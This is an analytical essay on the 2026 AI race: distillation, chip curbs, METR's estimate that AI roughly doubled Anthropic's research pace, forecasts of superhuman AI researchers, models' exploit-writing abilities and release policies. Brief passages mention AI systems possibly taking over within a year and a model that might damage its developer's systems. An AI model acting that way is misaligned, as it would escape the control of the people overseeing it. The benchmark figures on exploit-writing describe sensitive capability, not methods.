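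American companies say they have seen large-scale distillation of their models. In September 2026, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning. These accusations come from competitors, but a delay at Z.ai gives them some support. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, and that a person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation.

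If one company makes its models harder to distill, competitors that are behind may just distill another company's. Moonshot reportedly began distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy. To stop distillation, every developer near the frontier would have to protect its models, including developers with less to lose from being copied.

Distillation also involves a delay, because a follower cannot collect a model's answers until it has access to the model. It can shorten a follower's lag considerably but does not by itself put the follower ahead. Z.ai has not relied on copying alone. In November it released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model, and said a new design let it match models three or four times as large.

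### Access to chips

A developer that copies the leaders well still needs computing power for training. Chinese developers have rented American chips in foreign data centres, but a new US rule began to restrict this in November 2026. Moonshot is especially exposed to this rule. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing Moonshot's Kimi K3.

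Unnamed people familiar with Moonshot told reporters that it normally expects about six months between major releases. They said that if it lost all access to overseas computing power, which has not happened, it would expect the gap to grow to a year or more, delaying Kimi K4 until around the middle of 2027. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai has partly opened a data centre that runs on Chinese chips, but the new rule could still push GLM-5.5 into 2027.

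Longer intervals between releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were no further behind at release than the last. Suppose Moonshot's models are two months behind when they come out and the leader improves steadily. With a release every six months, the lag grows from two months to eight before the next model comes out, and averages five. With a release every twelve months, it grows from two months to fourteen and averages eight. Less computing power might also leave each new model further behind at release.

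China's lag would grow less than Moonshot's if other Chinese developers released their models in the meantime. The rule would increase China's lag more if it delayed all Chinese developers at once.

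## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

A company six months behind the leader today could be much closer or much further behind in a year, depending on whose research AI speeds up. If AI doubles the pace at both companies, the follower can reach the leader's current position in three months. If it doubles only the leader's pace, the follower will be 18 months behind in a year. If the leader's better models kept speeding up its own research, it alone would have an intelligence explosion. Nearly all of the 100-fold income gaps in Sytsma's simulations came from self-reinforcing technology of this kind.

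### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic introduced the measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had automated it.

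Claude "leads" a task when it does most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

Anthropic's own model did the rating, which is an obvious weakness. The measure can also make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose Claude's part in a typical task grew steadily from 50% to 80%, and the rater counted anything above 75% as leading. The share of tasks that Claude led would stay near zero for months and then rise sharply.

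Figures for code are even higher. Infobae reported in October 2026, citing Anthropic's filing to go public, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's average engineer shipped eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Some of the increase may be code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

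OpenAI measures how much its researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs by themselves. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that this use, measured at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. That figure measures how much AI the researchers consume, and the agents' results are more uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex programming tasks related to running finished models.

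### The bottleneck argument

Even if AI did almost all of a company's programming, progress might not be much faster. Suppose a new model takes a year to build, with six months of research and programming followed by a six-month training run. If AI makes the research and programming ten times faster, they take about 18 days, but the training run still takes six months. The company finishes in 6.6 months, so it is only 1.8 times as fast as before. Even instant research would not make it more than twice as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the process by a factor *k*:

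Overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/k)

*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up engineering by a factor of 1.6 but overall AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2. The formula gives this result if engineering makes up roughly 40% of the process. The essay gives three reasons for the difference. Engineering is only part of the labour, researchers also need computing power for experiments, and some progress comes from larger training runs and more data instead of better algorithms.

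The companies accept much of this argument. OpenAI warns in *Research acceleration* (2026) that overall progress will probably lag behind its measures of agent use. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the company's code but that research was not yet moving twice as fast.

However, AI could ease some of the bottlenecks. A better algorithm can shorten the training run, and a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The share *p* in the formula therefore grows as AI takes over more kinds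 of work.

### Measuring the pace itself

Measuring progress directly is better than inferring it from the amount of work AI does. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to measure it directly at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's evidence in a review published in May, which found that a staff survey had a sample too small and answer options too coarse to be very informative, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

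Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the new assessment worked. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. The main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and that month:

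| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

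That last step is the least certain, because progress can also speed up when people find a better method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably had more influence in late 2025. It is also unclear whether the acceleration extends to messier work without clear right answers.

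Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

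Even so, METR's assessment is the best available evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. METR took no payment from Anthropic and had far more access than other outsiders. Its estimate was higher than many experts expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's estimate was also close to Anthropic's private view. The public version of Anthropic's August report put the speed-up below two times, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version described a higher figure as plausible.

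### Forecasts of what comes next

The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo leads, shortened its forecasts within a week of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all of the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They used several methods:

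| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match today's 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for automated work | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

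The dates are less independent of one another than they look, because most of the methods depend on data from Anthropic or on METR's interpretation of it. If the true speed-up is 1.3 times, several of the dates will be too early for the same reason.

In August, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. A surprise that large could mean that the model was wrong or that the new estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

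In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He changed his mind mainly because of mathematics, where AI has since solved hundreds of important open problems, including one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours.

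The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence so far of AI asking powerful questions or founding new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI companies hardly need this, because they mostly want to know whether a new recipe makes a better model, not to understand why, as a mathematician would. For that purpose, persistently searching through known ideas may be enough.

This is a good reply to Ord, but it doesn't refute the bottleneck argument. A computer can check a finished proof with little computation, whereas checking that a training recipe works at full scale may require thousands of chips for weeks. A million promising ideas would therefore be much less useful to an AI company than a million proofs would be to a mathematician. The analogy with mathematics holds best where small experiments reliably predict the results of large ones.

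The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in late November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Even this forecast gives governments a reason to prepare, because a 20% chance within about two years is high for an event of this size.

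### How far to trust the forecasts

Forecasters have recently been too cautious more often than too bold. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies had passed that figure by July.

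Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, also concluded that she had underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that a model had reached about 12 hours by early March, although the confidence interval was 5 to 66 hours because the test had too few long tasks.

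The AI Futures Project erred in the other direction. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. But according to their November estimate, AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

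This record is a reason to take the 2027 forecasts seriously and to discount confident claims that nothing dramatic will happen soon. It provides less support for any particular date, because forecasters can extend trends in test scores and revenue, but nobody has yet seen a company automate its own research.

### Whether one developer would pull away

A forecast that AI will soon outdo human researchers doesn't establish how many companies will have such AI. Lifland and colleagues expect a very fast takeoff, but they think that if a company built a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method for training it, and perhaps its weights too. Astral Codex Ten notes that the AI Futures Project had earlier predicted that the United States would stay ahead of China in the near future. Both predictions could come true, since the United States could stay ahead without widening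 its lead.

Patel's reasoning also suggests that rivals could keep up. Patel argues that researchers could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier because the main ideas were already known. If progress mostly comes from combining known ideas, a rival with comparable AI should find the same combinations.

Paul Christiano, who argued for a gradual takeoff against Bostrom and Yudkowsky, now expects very rapid progress soon. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano thinks AI systems themselves could take over within 6 to 12 months. If they did, the leading developer would lose control along with everyone else.

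Wargames, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, are another way to study a developer's lead. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) drew on them and has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race. Such games can reveal moves that planners had missed, but the organisers have to decide in advance how much AI speeds up each player's research, which is the main thing in dispute.

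The difference in speed between companies matters more than the leader's speed alone. Suppose the leader now makes progress at 1.9 times the old pace, and the follower starts six months behind, measured at the old pace. After a year at constant speeds, the follower's lag depends on its own speed-up:

| Follower's pace compared with before | Time needed to reach the leader's position |
|---|---|
| 1.0 times | 17 months |
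| 1.4 times | 9 months |
| 1.6 times | 6 months |
| 1.9 times | 3 months |

A follower that gets most of the leader's speed-up catches up in calendar time, while one that gets less than about two thirds of it falls further behind. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so it doesn't show which is happening. METR's lower figure of 1.4 times for all developers isn't clear evidence that Anthropic is pulling away, because both of METR's explanations for the difference concern the scores. Anthropic's earlier results may be understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

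Companies can also get some of the speed-up by using a competitor's models. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Google DeepMind gains much less from its own models, which are worse at programming and research, but that its staff may be using Anthropic's models under a deal for computing power. A leader can limit this by keeping its best models to itself. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when the data include its unreleased models, so comparisons between released models may miss part of its lead.

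The redactions in METR's assessment show that Anthropic is already guarding this kind of advantage. The company said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Rivals may have similar secrets, but Anthropic evidently believes they could still learn from the redacted material.

If AI eventually does all AI research, computing power may matter more than secrets. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described a scenario in which AI builds its own successors and only computing power limits the pace. In that scenario, a rival that stole the leader's model weights could overtake the leader if it had more chips.

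## Security-relevant abilities in general-purpose models, and how developers release them

A company that speeds up its research gets better models sooner, and those models may also be better at breaking into computers, whether or not the company intended it. If dangerous abilities come with general ability, every developer that gets near the frontier will have models that governments want to control. Developers can sell their models with much less worry if they can leave those abilities out. Most of the evidence concerns hacking, because a computer can check whether an attack has worked.

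### The jump of April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release publicly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to that machine. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic attributes the model's ability to find such flaws to its general strength in programming and reasoning.

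AISI also found a large improvement. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete the 32-step attack on AISI's simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, also succeeded in three of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulated network that no earlier model had completed.

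Finding a flaw is only the start of an attack. The attacker must also write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something forbidden, such as running the attacker's own code. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, tested this skill for Anthropic:

| Test | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript software | Ran its own code in 21 cases | No other model did so in the same set-up |
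| ExploitGym: 898 flaws in widely used software, two hours each | 157 successes | Claude Opus 4.6: 15 |
| SCONE-bench: simulated theft from 12 programs that hold cryptocurrency | $35 million | Next best model: about $20 million |

For one of the Chrome flaws, Mythos Preview used a technique that Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's creators, had discussed with another expert. They had dismissed it as too complex, and nobody had published it.

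Some observers thought Anthropic had exaggerated the jump in Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, since GPT-5.5 seemed about as good. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* attributes part of the disagreement to people testing an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Many of the tests were also too easy to separate Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5. Easy tests can hide differences between other models too. On CyberGym, an older test, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports scores of 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.6% for Opus 4.6, which looks like a moderate improvement. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview had ten times as many successes as Opus 4.6.

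AISI also estimates the length of hacking tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR's data on software engineering, a broader field, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. The two rates should be similar if hacking ability grows out of general programming ability, but also if developers had trained their models equally hard for both.

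Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat AISI's trend, but AISI could not tell by how much because its test had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI has since built harder tests, but Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult simulated network AISI had made.

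Success on a simulated network does not show that a model could break into a well-defended bank, but Anthropic, Meta and Google have confirmed that their models got into real outside systems during tests in 2026.

### Removing hacking material from training

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro comes closer to an experiment, because the company trained versions of the model with and without hacking material. Andreas Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) summarises the company's account. Moonshot noticed that the model got better at writing exploits as the later stages of its training grew. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the model's practice problems. For the version it planned to publish, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

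Moonshot then gave each version a set of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run its own code. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
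| Kimi K3, the earlier model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with hacking material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a competing open-weight model | 85.7% |

The released model kept 83% of the improvement over Kimi K3. This figure slightly understates the effect of the removal, because scores have little room to rise near the top of the scale. The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. On a log-odds scale, like the one behind CAISI's ability scores, the released model kept 73% of the improvement.

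The test may also be very small, since all four scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21 (7, 19, 17 and 18). If there were only 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer after the removal, which could easily be luck, while the released model solved ten more than Kimi K3, which is much less likely to be luck. Moonshot's figures are therefore better evidence that hacking ability remained after the removal than that the removal reduced it.

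One explanation is that a model good enough at programming can work out how to write exploits without studying them. This would support the premise that nobody can cleanly remove the harmful part of a general system. It would also count against The Decoder's suggestion that Kimi K3 was weak at hacking because Claude's answers contained few examples of attacks, since Kimi K3.1 Pro improved enormously after Moonshot removed such examples.

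But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, covering hundreds of kinds of work. Moonshot filtered only the later stages, so the new model still had whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking from its first and largest body of text. Practice at ordinary programming may only have helped the model use that knowledge. To find out whether general ability is enough for hacking, a developer would have to train a model without hacking material at any stage.

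The filter may also have missed a lot of relevant data. Ordinary programming data contains many bug reports and fixes, which can teach a model about security flaws even if nobody has labelled them as security-related.

General programming ability improved much less than hacking did. On Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, the score rose only from 55.95% to 61.2%. Something more specific might have helped the model to hack, but a small gain in reliability could also have had a large effect, because an exploit usually fails if any one of its steps fails. If an exploit takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed in about 35% of cases, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time will succeed in about 82%.

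Moonshot ran these tests itself, but AISI has since confirmed that the published model has strong hacking abilities. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Chinese model matched Anthropic's best model of June 2026 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

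Developers of closed models can leave the ability in place and control who uses it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for the general public and has extra safeguards that block certain risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. Such controls do not work for open-weight models, because users who have the weights can remove the safeguards, and they also fail if someone steals a closed model's weights.

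The difficulty of removing hacking ability is therefore a much bigger problem for Moonshot than for Anthropic. A government that accepted this could restrict open-weight models or demand better protection against theft while still letting companies sell general-purpose AI to almost everyone.

### A trial in a biology laboratory

Governments also worry that AI could help people make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether AI helped beginners with laboratory work related to making viruses. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants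 worked alone in a real laboratory, without written protocols or a teacher, and had to choose their own materials.

AI gave no significant help on the main measure, which was how many people completed all three core tasks (growing cells, copying DNA and producing a harmless virus). Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, because so few people in either group finished. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Other results were more favourable to AI. Of the people with AI, 69% grew cells, compared with 55% of those without it, and they did so about six days sooner. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an unplanned analysis combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues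 estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range was still wide, from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

Part of the difficulty was the physical lab work. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how to handle a pipette, and the models could not do the lab work for participants, whereas in the hacking tests the model carried out the attack itself. The models also made scientific mistakes, often recommending the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but beginners will still lack manual skill.

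The hacking and biology tests took place at different times, so they don't show that AI helps with hacking but not with biology. As late as February 2026, according to Cheng and colleagues, the best models could barely write exploits even with most defences switched off. An estimate of the danger of AI hacking based on models from mid-2025 would have been badly wrong by April 2026. The biology trial is good evidence that high scores on written biology tests did not translate into laboratory skill in 2025, but much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

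Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because of the model's hacking skills, and was less worried about biology. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk of a catastrophe from new kinds of biological or chemical weapons would stay low even if everyone could use the model.

### The case for gradual release

Christiano's argument for a gradual takeoff assumes that other people will already have slightly weaker systems when the strongest one arrives. This will be true only if developers sell or publish models as they develop them. Gradual release therefore affects both safety and whether a lead gives a developer power.

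One benefit of gradual release is that people can adapt. A bank that has used several generations of AI will have trained its staff, found some of the typical failures and changed its security rules before a much stronger model appears. If a company developed AGI in secret and released it all at once, the bank would have to do all of this while criminals were using the same system.

Defenders can also get a head start if the developer gives them a model first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, giving access to 11 large partners, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to groups that work on open-source security. When the model finds a flaw, Anthropic or a partner tells the people responsible for the software and gives them time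 to fix it before Anthropic publishes the details. A criminal who later gets an equally good model cannot use that flaw against anyone who has installed the update.

This head start lasted about seven months if Kimi K3.1 Pro marks its end. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Moonshot promised to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months, so the early end of their range was about right. Seven months is enough time to fix a web browser, which updates itself, but may be too short for hospitals and factories with old equipment.

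Release also lets outsiders see what AI can do. Governments can test a model and warn companies, as AISI did after evaluating Mythos Preview. Rivals learn how far behind they are, which can make them race harder but also gives them a chance to prepare a defence before the leader has a much stronger system.

Moonshot makes a similar case for open weights. According to Maier, the company argues that capability should spread gradually and that open models help defenders, such as people checking old software that rarely gets a security review. It also says that an open release should not be more capable than existing closed models.

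Developers also have a strong financial reason to sell access to their models. Once partners' free credits run out, Anthropic charges them $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. Training frontier models is so expensive that few companies could keep doing it without revenue. If one company refuses to sell, its customers can go to a competitor, which can then spend the revenue on its next model.

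### Why gradual release may not be enough

A company can release models gradually and still keep the best one for itself. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it. Before giving them access, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking the model's behaviour, which it had never done before, because it worried the model might damage the company's systems. During those six weeks, nobody outside the company could adapt to the model except any partners and testers who already had access.

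Those six weeks matter more as AI speeds up research. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, which is METR's main estimate for Anthropic, a company makes as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in more than 11. Counting the six weeks before release, a rival that matches each new model four months after its release is also five and a half months behind what the leader has in-house.

The steps between models can also be too large for anyone to adjust to. In one generation, from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to its Mythos Preview, exploit-writing went from rare to routine on some tests. Releasing models as soon as they were ready would not have made this jump smaller. Anthropic could have released weaker intermediate versions first, but only if it had recognised the jump during training.

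Rivals also learn from each release. They can distil a model that Anthropic or OpenAI sells, by training their own models on its outputs. Limiting a model to about 50 organisations makes large-scale distillation harder, but every competitor still learns from the announcement that such a model is possible. That knowledge cannot explain GPT-5.5, which came out too soon after Mythos Preview to be an imitation, but it may have helped the companies that followed later.

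These objections are in some tension. A company that keeps its best model in-house teaches its rivals less but loses revenue and customers to them, while one that sells everything earns more but cannot keep its lead for long. The most worrying case for anyone who fears a decisive advantage is a company that earns enough from selling older or weaker models to develop much stronger ones in secret, because gradual release would then fund the advantage it was supposed to prevent.

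A developer that sells access to a model can withdraw it if it proves dangerous, but nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them. The Decoder quotes AISI's warning that open models with growing hacking skills create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Gradual release is meant to let people learn from mistakes, which works less well if they cannot undo the release that caused one.

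### What companies have sold and what they have kept

In 2026 developers used almost every kind of release, from keeping a model entirely in-house to publishing its weights:

| Developer and model | When | What outsiders got |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | April | Access for more than 50 organisations, for defensive security work |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September | A version for the public and another with different safeguards |
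| OpenAI, an unreleased mathematics model | October | 722 manuscripts, but no access to the model |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | October and November | Paid access first, then the weights |
| Mistral, Large 4 | October | The weights |
| Amazon, Ergo | December | The weights |

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, notes that Mythos Preview was the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer initially withheld from the public altogether. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 out of general caution, whereas Anthropic could point to specific flaws its model had found. Anthropic's decision was voluntary and not required by its own safety policy, so another company in the same position might have released the model or told nobody about it.

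Anthropic did not use the restriction to keep the model from competitors, since its partners included Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models. It also relaxed the restriction quickly. By July the public could use Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards. In October Anthropic opened three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply to use its most capable models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI also requires organisations to register before they can use its best hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

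OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts are a better example of a company keeping a model to itself. OpenAI posted them on 6 October 2026, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month. Mowshowitz's October post *New Math from OpenAI* adds that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Mathematicians could read and use the results but could not put their own questions to the model. Competitors learned that such a system was possible, but they had only finished papers to learn from and could not distil the model.

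OpenAI chose to publish those results, which brought it prestige and had little obvious military use. A company might act differently if its model found a way to break an important code. British signals intelligence kept its discovery of public-key cryptography secret for years, and outsiders had no way to know about it. The record of AI releases is limited as evidence in the same way, because it shows only what companies chose to disclose, and a company hoarding something very valuable would try to hide it.

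The open-weight releases came from companies that were months behind the leaders, so they may not show that a leader would share its best model. The Rundown AI reported in December, in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's programming test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. A follower has less to lose by publishing a model, since customers who want the best one will go elsewhere anyway, and it may gain users, outside improvements and a reputation. Amazon also earns money when people rent its computers to run models.

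Moonshot justified publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro by saying that closed models which had been public for at least three months were better at hacking. This reasoning suggests that Moonshot would keep the weights private if it had the best model in the world. Chinese developers have already become more careful as their models have improved. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking skills, and Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

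So far, companies have sold much more of their AI technology than they have kept to themselves. The leaders have usually offered customers some version of a new model within months, and followers have given away comparable models some months later. Companies chose some of the delays in release, and governments ordered others. The leaders keep their newest models to themselves for a few weeks or months, and they also keep their research methods and the unrestricted use of their models' dangerous abilities. This fits Christiano's prediction that a company with better technology will usually sell it, and looks little like the secretive growth of UberTool, Hanson's imaginary company.

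The incentive to sell access could weaken if AI becomes much more useful for research. A chip serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time. Today, revenue from customers pays for more chips, so selling access also helps a company's research. But if the leading company's AI could improve itself quickly enough, the company might gain more from using its computing power for research than from selling it. The company would then have a reason to sell less just when its lead mattered most, unless it needed the money, feared losing its customers or had a government that insisted on access.

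## How governments have treated frontier AI

Governments have begun to influence when companies may sell their best models, as people who think state control is inevitable would expect. The United States provides the best test so far. Most of the leading developers are American, and President Trump returned to office in January 2025 opposed to regulating them, so a general fondness for rules cannot explain what the administration did next. Its main steps in 2026 were:

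| Date | Step | Legal basis | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Pentagon memorandum on AI strategy | The defense secretary's authority over contracts | New contracts must allow "any lawful use" of AI |
| 24 February | Threat to compel Anthropic | Defense Production Act | Anthropic kept its limits, and the Pentagon blacklisted it |
| 2 June | Executive order on frontier models | Presidential order, with no new statute | Developers may give the government early access for up to 30 days |
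| 12 June | Letter to Anthropic | Export-control law | Anthropic's two strongest models went offline; full access returned on 1 July |
| 26 June | Request to OpenAI | A request, with no public order | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners at first |
| 19 November | Rule on remote access to chips | Export-control law | Advanced chips need a licence if their data centre supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies |

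### The Pentagon's terms

The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, wanted the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. It also gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services, so that suppliers could not forbid uses the law allows.

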